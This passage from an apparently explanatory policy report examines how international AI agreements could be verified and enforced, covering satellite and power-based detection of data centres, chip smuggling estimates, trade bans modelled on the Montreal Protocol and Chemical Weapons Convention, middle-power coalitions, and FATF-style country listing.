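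These gaps mattered little because North Korea announced its tests. China has announced none since 1996, but in February 2026 the United States accused it of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020. An American official put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The head of the CTBTO confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for the network to identify the cause (Floyd, 2026). The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

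Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the wave ratios were consistent with an explosion, but he thought a natural event was still possible because the signal was weak and came from a single station (Connecticut Public (2026)). The network could not resolve the dispute, but it gave experts outside both governments some evidence for checking the American claim.

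### What an AI programme reveals

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and most modern AI sites release it through equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of these sites, also looks for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). Any one of these could belong to a factory, but together they usually indicate a data centre. Infrared images can add evidence of heat.

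Electricity records are useful too, because a data centre draws a lot of power day and night, while most offices use much less after working hours. But cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories have similarly steady demand. A foreign government would also need the local power company's records, which a hostile state is unlikely to hand over.

Purchases from foreign suppliers leave records in other countries. An AI project needs chips, and Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that data centres have many other specialised parts whose suppliers could reveal a hidden site. Hiring can also reveal a project, as can a sudden drop in published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb.

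Network traffic is harder to interpret. A site that serves customers exchanges data with them constantly, and data centres that train one model together have to exchange a lot of data with each other. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not necessarily its volume. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect these patterns, though there is little public evidence of how well they can do so.

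People inside a programme can reveal its purpose, which a photograph usually cannot. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention had failed to detect. The convention had no inspectors. But the programme had been running for about 15 years when a senior scientist first defected in 1989, so members of an AI agreement could not rely on defectors to warn them in time.

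### How much power do 100,000 chips need?

The usual yardstick for AI compute is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. An "H100-equivalent" is the amount of other hardware that can do as much computing as one H100. An Nvidia server with eight of these chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. The power needed for a cluster of 100,000 is therefore:

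- Servers: 100,000 × 1.28 kilowatts = about 128 megawatts.
- Other computing equipment: Epoch AI adds 14%, which brings the total to about 145 megawatts.
- Cooling and electrical losses: Epoch multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, giving a peak of roughly 175 to 205 megawatts for the whole site.

The final figure is about as much power as 150,000 American homes use on average.

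xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis is a good comparison because its size is public. It had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and later grew to 200,000 chips, with an expected capacity of 300 megawatts. Half of that is 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips, which is somewhat below the calculated peak. A study from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, reports that estimates based on the cooling equipment at Colossus ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts. At about 1.9 kilowatts per chip for the whole site, an analyst would have inferred anywhere from 105,000 to 265,000 chips. This is accurate enough to show that Colossus is a major site, but not to enforce a precise limit on chips.

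The estimate also depends on the chips, because some deliver more computing capacity per megawatt than others. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts to run chips equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, gets the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s from 946 megawatts (Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026)). The 145 megawatts in the example could therefore mean about 69,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei's chips or 170,000 with Nvidia's newer ones. An observer who cannot tell which chips are inside could be wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

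### Current surveys of data centres

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch has concentrated on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and is still adding others. For individual sites, it expects its estimates of computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify cooling equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building.

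The Horinger site is a useful test because it is in China, where Epoch AI has fewer public records to work with. Satellite pictures show builders clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and some of its cooling fans showed coloured streaks. Satellites can photograph each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving fan blades leave streaks in the picture. Epoch therefore concluded that the building was operating. In March 2026 another building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch judged that it was not yet fully in use. Three buildings were operating by August, but Horinger had only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*.

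Satellite pictures can also disprove a public claim. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. FAS found that workers had not finished the foundations that month and that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

But FAS also concluded that satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centres without other information. Epoch usually begins with news reports, company announcements or other databases, and then looks for the site. Its Horinger estimates also relied on a local government notice and company statements. A government that wanted to hide a data centre would publish none of this. The surveys therefore show that outsiders can measure large sites well once they know where they are, but are weaker evidence that outsiders could find a secret one.

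The chance of finding a site depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four sizes, starting from the assumption that nobody is trying to hide them:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible signs | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 100 megawatts | Very large halls and extensive power and cooling equipment | High, and difficult to hide |
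| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers that look out of place beside a fairly small building | Good without concealment |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The dividing line at 10,000 H100-equivalents relies on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and secret sources, but a government that deliberately concealed a site would make their work harder. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

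### Smuggled and untracked chips

Another approach is to count the chips that factories have made and trace who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten use data in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave around a million unaccounted for, though this is a rough judgement with no error range. They treat this figure as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a single cluster of a million H100s would need more than a gigawatt of power and would be among the most conspicuous sites in the world.

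Smuggling accounts for some of the missing chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch reduced this number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then added an allowance for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of illicit sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gave 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch put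 this at anywhere from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, had estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because both drew on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Trade statistics are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, though customs records can disagree for other reasons.

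Some smuggled chips may be in data centres that Epoch has already mapped, because selling these chips is legal inside China and buyers have little reason to hide them from the Chinese authorities. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which suggests that many others are in server rooms too small to be found by satellite.

### What outside observers cannot see

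The monitoring network run from Vienna directly detects nuclear tests, which are themselves forbidden. Finding a data centre shows only that its owner has the capacity to do something forbidden, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run weather forecasts, and the building looks the same in each case.

TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia to serve its users, and has no current plans to train models there. Satellites will be able to confirm that the company has built the site, but they could not detect a later decision to use it for training.

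It can even be unclear who owns a data centre's chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists the chips at a 221-megawatt site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, only as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The site's operator has said that it handles training, but an observer has to take its word for that. Detailed measurements of electricity use may help to distinguish training from other work, though Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), expect this to be difficult if a well-resourced state tries to disguise it. Such measurements would usually require the host's cooperation.

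An agreement could avoid part of this problem by requiring members to declare every large data centre, whatever its purpose. Satellites could then help to expose an undeclared one, and nobody would have to prove what it was computing. A non-member would have no duty to declare its data centres, so if other governments threatened it over a large site, that site might be an ordinary cloud business.

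Size limits would not catch scattered projects either. Engineers are getting better at training one model across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings. This may be more practical because very few companies make advanced chips, but it would not account for chips that have already been smuggled.

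### Why better algorithms weaken detection

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. An agreement that set a fixed limit on training compute would therefore allow models to become more dangerous each year. Its members could lower the limit, but they would then need to detect smaller clusters.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, 10²⁵ FLOP or, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find has around 10,000 H100s. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight years. Satellite surveillance is therefore a reasonable check on the 10²⁷ FLOP limit, since breaking it within a year would take nearly 80,000 H100s, but a poor check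 on the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, which a cluster of 1,000, too small to find reliably, could reach in a month.

If better algorithms halved training compute every year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need a tenth of that in a little over three years. The 10,000-chip cluster could then train it in under ten months. More efficient chips also make detection harder, because the same compute fits in a smaller building with less cooling.

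The largest AI data centres are becoming easier to detect as they grow. The power capacity of the world's largest has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. A country that wants to lead in AI will probably still need enormous sites, and other governments will probably find them. Detection is much less promising against a country content to reach today's level a few years late. If today's models are already dangerous enough to restrict, that country is also a concern. Tight control of new chips would stop its hidden stock from growing, but better algorithms would let it train more capable models on the chips it already had.

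## Trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty

If a government finds a large data centre in a non-member country, trade restrictions are one way to influence what happens there. Several treaties require members to stop trading certain goods with non-members. The best known is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has now joined it. Some researchers want a group of medium-sized countries to use similar pressure to bring the United States and China under shared AI rules.

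### How the Montreal Protocol penalised staying out

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals once common in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories, break down this ozone. They do the same damage wherever they are released, so a country could keep making CFCs while others paid to protect the ozone layer. It could also win business from competitors that had stopped, a shift in production that economists call "leakage".

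*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol (UNEP) required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Another ban covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The negotiators also planned a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members dropped this plan in 1993 because experts found that detecting the traces would be very expensive or impossible.

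A country could avoid the bans without joining the treaty if it met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. Members also could no longer subtract their exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption, which gave exporting countries a reason to urge their customers to join.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply. From 1990 they were also promised money from the Multilateral Fund, which richer members set up to cover the extra costs of compliance. The fund had $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China, and received about $500 million for each of the next two three-year periods. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, puts total contributions at $2.27 billion by July 2007.

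By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 countries still outside it had a combined population of only about 120 million. When East Timor ratified it in September 2009, the treaty became the first environmental treaty with universal membership (de Anzizu, 2023, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*).

### Did the trade bans bring countries in?

The bans were in the original 1987 text, but very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the 1990 meeting that created the Fund. India and China had said they would join only with enough financial help. India had been planning to make more CFCs. It joined in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and payments became available, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The threat to trade was not enough on its own to bring India in, though it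 may have been necessary.

South Korea is better evidence for the trade bans. It was quickly becoming self-sufficient in ozone-depleting chemicals, and it expected giving them up to cost much more than the Fund would pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to its main markets in America and Europe. It joined in 1992, while the third ban, which would have hit electronics hardest, was still under consideration. The threat may therefore have worked even though members later found that they could not carry it out.

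Substitutes also cost much less than industry had predicted. American manufacturers had argued that no acceptable alternatives existed, but in October 1986 DuPont, the leading American producer, announced that it could sell some within about five years if it had the right incentives. Texas Instruments redesigned its production and saved over $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. Barrett points out that the companies that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to make the new ones, so they gained a new market when the treaty closed their old one.

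Cheap substitutes made the trade threat more effective, because outsiders had little to lose by joining. The treaty in turn encouraged companies to develop the substitutes. The OECD concludes that nobody can measure each cause separately, but suggests a plausible sequence in which the Fund brought in India and China, leaving non-members with so few trading partners that nearly all were better off joining. A comparison of 647 environmental agreements found that those restricting economic activity tended to gain more members. However, governments may put such restrictions mainly into treaties they already expect to succeed.

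Barrett adds that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because a ban would also protect members' industries from losing production to countries outside the treaty. Sanctions that hurt the countries imposing them are less credible, and usually lose credibility as they become more severe.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Many ingredients of these weapons also have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by the risk they pose. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that Schedule 1 covers those with few or no peaceful uses, and no member may hold more than one tonne of them in total.

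| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin and other nerve agents | Exports banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Imports and exports banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Exports allowed with safeguards against misuse |

The first two rules appear in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Acts Online's *Transfers to States not party to this Convention* reproduces the duty to ensure that the buyer uses Schedule 3 chemicals only for permitted purposes. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), American exporters must get a certificate from the importing country's government.

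The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions mattered to countries with large chemical industries. Before the US Senate voted on the convention in April 1997, American manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports. The restrictions have had no visible effect on the four countries that had still not joined by 2025: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, Israel has signed but not ratified, and North Korea already faces much heavier sanctions. A government that thinks its security is at stake can tolerate a ban on trade in a few chemicals.

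Syria also stayed outside the convention for 16 years, and joined only under threat of attack. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia brokered a deal to avert the bombing, and Syria joined the convention on 14 September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country the following June.

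But Syria had not declared everything. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017, and had also used chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules because it has so many civilian uses. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected to the weapons programme, while Assad had declared fewer than 30. The threat of force had brought Syria into the treaty and led to the destruction of its declared stock, but inspectors still depended heavily on what Syria chose to tell them.

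### A middle-power agreement on AI

"Middle powers" are countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan, which have substantial economies but can't match the United States or China in AI. A detailed proposal for a binding agreement among middle powers aims to prevent any country or company, including those in the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The proposal's supporters do not assume that the United States or China will cooperate at first. They argue that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence, and that relying on the winner's goodwill would put their independence at risk even if the superintelligence worked safely.

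Members would submit to inspection and restrict trade with countries that did not. The measures would become harsher as an outsider's research became more dangerous:

1. From the start, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
2. If an outsider crossed agreed "red lines" in its research, members would tighten the export controls and then impose targeted sanctions.
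3. More dangerous work would bring broad embargoes and eventually complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Each red line would have a penalty set in advance, and all members would impose it together. An outsider would therefore know what to expect and could not easily retaliate against just one member.

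The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The population condition is harder for rich countries to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia have well over a quarter of the world's output but less than a tenth of the world's people. The EU and India together would roughly satisfy both conditions, so India, which spent decades objecting to the nuclear treaty's unequal rules, could be the most valuable recruit.

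In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggested a milder plan in an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Middle powers would let AI companies sell in their combined markets only if the companies accepted testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. By then, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for similar testing, but the appeal does not threaten to exclude anyone.

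The milder plan puts pressure on companies rather than governments, and requires much less. An American developer could comply even if the United States never joined, much as a non-member could avoid the ozone treaty's bans by meeting its limits. But a company could still train a dangerous model and use it only internally, or supply it only to its own government. It could also stop selling in member countries. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its open-weight models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation.

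### How large would a coalition need to be?

A simple example can compare the two plans. Suppose the outsider is the United States, with about 26% of world output, while China has about 17%. Suppose also that losing all foreign trade would cost the United States 8% of its national income each year, and losing all foreign sales of AI would cost 1%. These two percentages are invented. If the loss is proportional to the coalition's share of the economy outside the United States, the results are:

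| Coalition's share of world output | Share of the economy outside the US | US loss from full isolation | US loss from AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 2.2% of income | 0.3% of income |
| 40% | 54% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 57% (everyone except the US and China) | 77% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| 74% (everyone except the US) | 100% | 8% | 1% |

The United States would join the treaty when exclusion cost it more than it expected to gain from unrestricted AI. If it valued that gain at 3% of income a year, full isolation would cost more once the coalition produced about 28% of world output. At 7%, the coalition would need about 65% of world output, which it could reach only with China. Above 8%, no coalition would be large enough.

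Under the milder plan, American companies would lose foreign sales but would have to give up much less to keep them. If testing and delays cost 0.3% of national income, a coalition with about 22% of world output would be enough. The agreement against superintelligence would impose a similar penalty in its early stages, apart from its export controls, but the United States would have to give up much more to join. The agreement therefore depends on outsiders believing that members would carry out the later steps.

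The outsider's view of the danger also matters. Suppose again that unrestricted AI would be worth 7% of income if all went well, but with a 3% chance of a catastrophe costing a full year's income. The expected gain would fall to about 3.8%, and the coalition needed would shrink from 65% of world output to 35%. At a risk of about 6.5% the gain would disappear, and the country would want to stop even without sanctions. This assumes that stopping removes the danger, which is true only if rivals stop too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to reach the related conclusion that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions.

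The middle-power proposal relies on the same change in incentives. As the coalition grew, either leader could badly weaken the other by joining it, which might persuade both to join. But the coalition would have to act early, because a government that believed it was a few years from decisive superiority might accept enormous temporary losses. The proposal acknowledges that even complete isolation might then fail. Its last resort is self-defence, which is hardly credible against a nuclear power, and many international lawyers would deny that research can count as an armed attack.

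### What the middle powers control

A few middle powers have more influence over AI than their economic size suggests, because they supply equipment, materials and chips that the leading AI countries cannot quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors for those machines. Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive chemical coating used to print chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI processors, though Taiwan relies on American protection and would be unlikely to found a coalition against Washington.

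Losing these inputs would affect the United States and China differently. The Netherlands already refuses to sell ASML's most advanced machines to China, so it has less left to withhold. American companies could still use the chips and factories they already had. A halt in memory supplies might slow new data centres within months, but a ban on new chip-printing machines would take years to have its full effect. ASML's machines also contain American components, so the United States could disrupt their production in return.

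Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a bargain in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to its best AI. Allies might fear that the United States would break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. One idea is to give them "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. Forethought considers this far outside what governments would currently discuss. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* more modestly recommends that middle powers use their strength in manufacturing and robotics to gain bargaining power without cutting valuable ties.

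### Dependence and retaliation

Members would need the same American AI they were trying to restrict. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, notes that most middle powers rely heavily on American technology companies to build and run critical infrastructure. A ban on American AI services could therefore disrupt a member's own businesses and hospitals long before it changed US policy.

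Members could try to build their own models. Reed reports that the policy analyst Anton Leicht estimates this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. But if the agreement aimed to slow frontier AI, its members would have to explain why they were building more of it, and they would need to apply the same inspections to themselves.

Retaliation could also cost members more than their sanctions cost the United States. Suppose a small trading country would lose 25% of its income without any foreign trade. By the rule used in the example, losing only the American market would cost it about 6.5% of its income, three times the percentage that a coalition with 20% of world output could cost the United States. A country such as Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States, would lose far more. The ozone treaty's members faced no comparable losses,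 because their bans cost little and protected their own producers.

The proposed agreement would spread the cost of retaliation among all members. Washington could still make leaving early attractive by offering individual members exemptions or threatening them. The first version of the proposal did not address this problem. Heavy penalties for leaving are one possible remedy, but they might deter governments already under American pressure from joining.

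An AI policy adviser said at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Leicht draws the opposite conclusion in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He calls the pursuit of influence over the leading AI countries unrealistic and wants safety advocates in middle powers to concentrate on how people use AI there. His objection is strong against a plan to stop superintelligence, because the leading countries may value superintelligence more than all their trade with the coalition. It is weaker against a testing requirement, which would cost companies relatively little.

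Even testing may need the US government's permission, however. The Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. By October 2026 it had reversed this decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. A similar request could force developers to choose between obeying their own government and selling in the coalition's markets. Companies would press the government to give way only if those markets were worth a great deal to them.

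### Would trade law allow it?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid import and export bans, and require a member to treat similar goods from all other members equally. A ban that applied only to countries outside a treaty could break both rules. The WTO does allow exceptions, including measures needed to protect human life or essential security interests. De Anzizu argues that WTO rules do not prevent restrictions on countries outside a treaty if these match the restrictions that treaty members apply to each other. No country had challenged the ozone treaty's bans at the WTO by 1997, but by then almost every country had joined the treaty, so few were left to object.

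The market-access plan would be easier to defend under these rules. If French and Canadian developers had to pass the same tests as American and Chinese ones, the coalition could present the requirement as an ordinary product standard. It would still need to show that the tests served a safety purpose and did not favour local companies. Trade in AI services comes under a separate WTO agreement, under which each country's duties depend partly on which markets it has promised to open.

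A broad embargo would be much harder to justify, because it would block goods that have nothing to do with AI. Members could invoke the security exception, but they would have to argue that a foreign company's research was a grave enough threat to justify refusing its country's cars and grain. The United States could also retaliate without waiting for a WTO ruling, so even a lawful measure might start a trade war.

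## Listing countries with weak rules, from money laundering to AI

Governments that impose a trade ban have to agree on it and then bear its costs. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime), leaves banks to apply much of the pressure on countries with weak rules. The FATF has 40 members, but about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its rules. Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, wants a similar body to assess countries' AI rules and publicly name the countries whose rules fall short.

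### How the FATF reaches countries that never joined

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, according to Trager (2026) in *Foreign Affairs*. No parliament had to ratify a treaty. The FATF started with 16 members and now includes every major financial centre. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that apply the same standards, and FATF (2025) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the whole network. The FATF uses the word "jurisdiction" because some places with their own financial laws, such as Hong Kong, are not states.

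The standards are 40 public recommendations. For example, governments should make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and make sure investigators can find out who really owns a company. Experts from other countries check each government's laws against the recommendations and rate its results in 11 areas, such as whether prosecutors win money-laundering cases. For Canada's latest assessment, a team from six member countries and a regional body held over 80 sessions in three weeks and interviewed about 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). The team's 400-page report rated Canada better at understanding its risks than at enforcing its laws, and gave it three years to act on twelve main points.

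The FATF can put a country that does badly on one of two lists. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to fix them by set dates. The black list is for the worst cases, which in October 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* explains that the FATF wants banks to check dealings with Myanmar more closely, and wants governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. Countermeasures can include refusing to let a listed country's banks open branches.

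The FATF cannot give orders to banks, so national regulators pass on its lists. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) describes how the American regulator, FinCEN, told US banks to consider the latest changes when reviewing their procedures. Grey-listing a country does not by itself oblige American banks to do extra checks on every customer from there, but banks often do more than the law requires because mistakes are expensive. TD Bank processed over $400 million for a laundering network without reporting it promptly, and paid about $3.1 billion in penalties, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). A bank with little business in a blacklisted country may find it safer to leave.

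### Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the grey list

Côte d'Ivoire is not a FATF member, but it belongs to the West African regional body. The FATF put it on the grey list on 25 October 2024 because it was poor at detecting and preventing illicit payments. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* reports that the government agreed to an action plan, then tightened bank supervision, improved access to company ownership information, and increased investigations and prosecutions. In June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete. Assessors visited to check that the reforms were working and could last, and the country came off the list on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco.

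Vietnam has been on the grey list since 2023 and is moving more slowly. The FATF has told it to make tangible improvements by February 2027 or face further steps. Iran has been under pressure for much longer, and The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reports that the FATF is still calling on it to criminalise terrorist financing. Iran and North Korea already face much heavier sanctions, so being on the black list probably adds little.

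### What a listing costs

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and used machine learning to choose which other differences between the countries to control for. The estimated effect is very large, and grey-listing may not have caused all of it, because countries with weak financial rules often have other problems that put off investors.

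A 2016 Center for Global Development study of payment messages between banks found a smaller effect on a different measure. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Leaving the list may not reverse the damage, since banks still make their own judgements about risk. But governments do not need a precise estimate of the harm to want to avoid being listed. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, made its reforms without one.

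### Criticisms of the lists

A government can pass the laws it needs to get off the list and then do little to enforce them. In the world's least developed countries, assessors found low effectiveness in 84% of the results they rated, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Rich countries also break the rules. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked more than 3,700 firms around the world to set up companies. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to reform, asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries.

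Critics also say the lists harm people who have nothing to do with crime. A bank can pay a huge fine for missing a money launderer, but usually pays nothing for turning away a charity or a migrant who sends money home. In its statements, the FATF tells governments not to disrupt aid, legitimate charities or remittances, and in June 2026 it added humanitarian exemptions to its rules on terrorism sanctions, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026). Such statements do little to change the bank's incentives. The FATF has also agreed to tailor its assessments to countries with little capacity, which could at least keep those countries from using scarce staff on minor requirements.

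Politics also affects who gets listed. The first list, in 2000, named 15 places, none of which was then a member. The FATF has since grey-listed several of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, so membership does not prevent listing. But the members decide together, and they have their own interests. In 2021 India's foreign minister said that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan did have serious weaknesses, and it prosecuted several militant leaders while it was listed, so the decision to keep it listed could have been both political and justified.

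### The 2023 proposal to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying this approach to AI. A new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or individual AI projects. It would check whether a country's regulation of AI met international standards, and the country's own regulators would deal with its developers. In aviation and shipping, international bodies similarly set standards and check how governments apply them.

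Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI in uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries. Certification could require countries to adopt these bans, so each new member would add to the pressure on those still outside. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could begin with a small set of shared standards.

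*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests combining monitoring with practical help for governments that lack the staff to regulate AI. A country that met the standards could get more access to advanced AI.

The import ban would be hard to apply. Members of the ozone treaty dropped a similar ban on products made with CFCs because traces of the chemicals were too difficult to detect. AI may leave no trace in a product, and a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to help design a car part. A ban on AI services themselves would be easier to enforce, since the seller and the model are usually known.

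### The 2026 plan for a standards body

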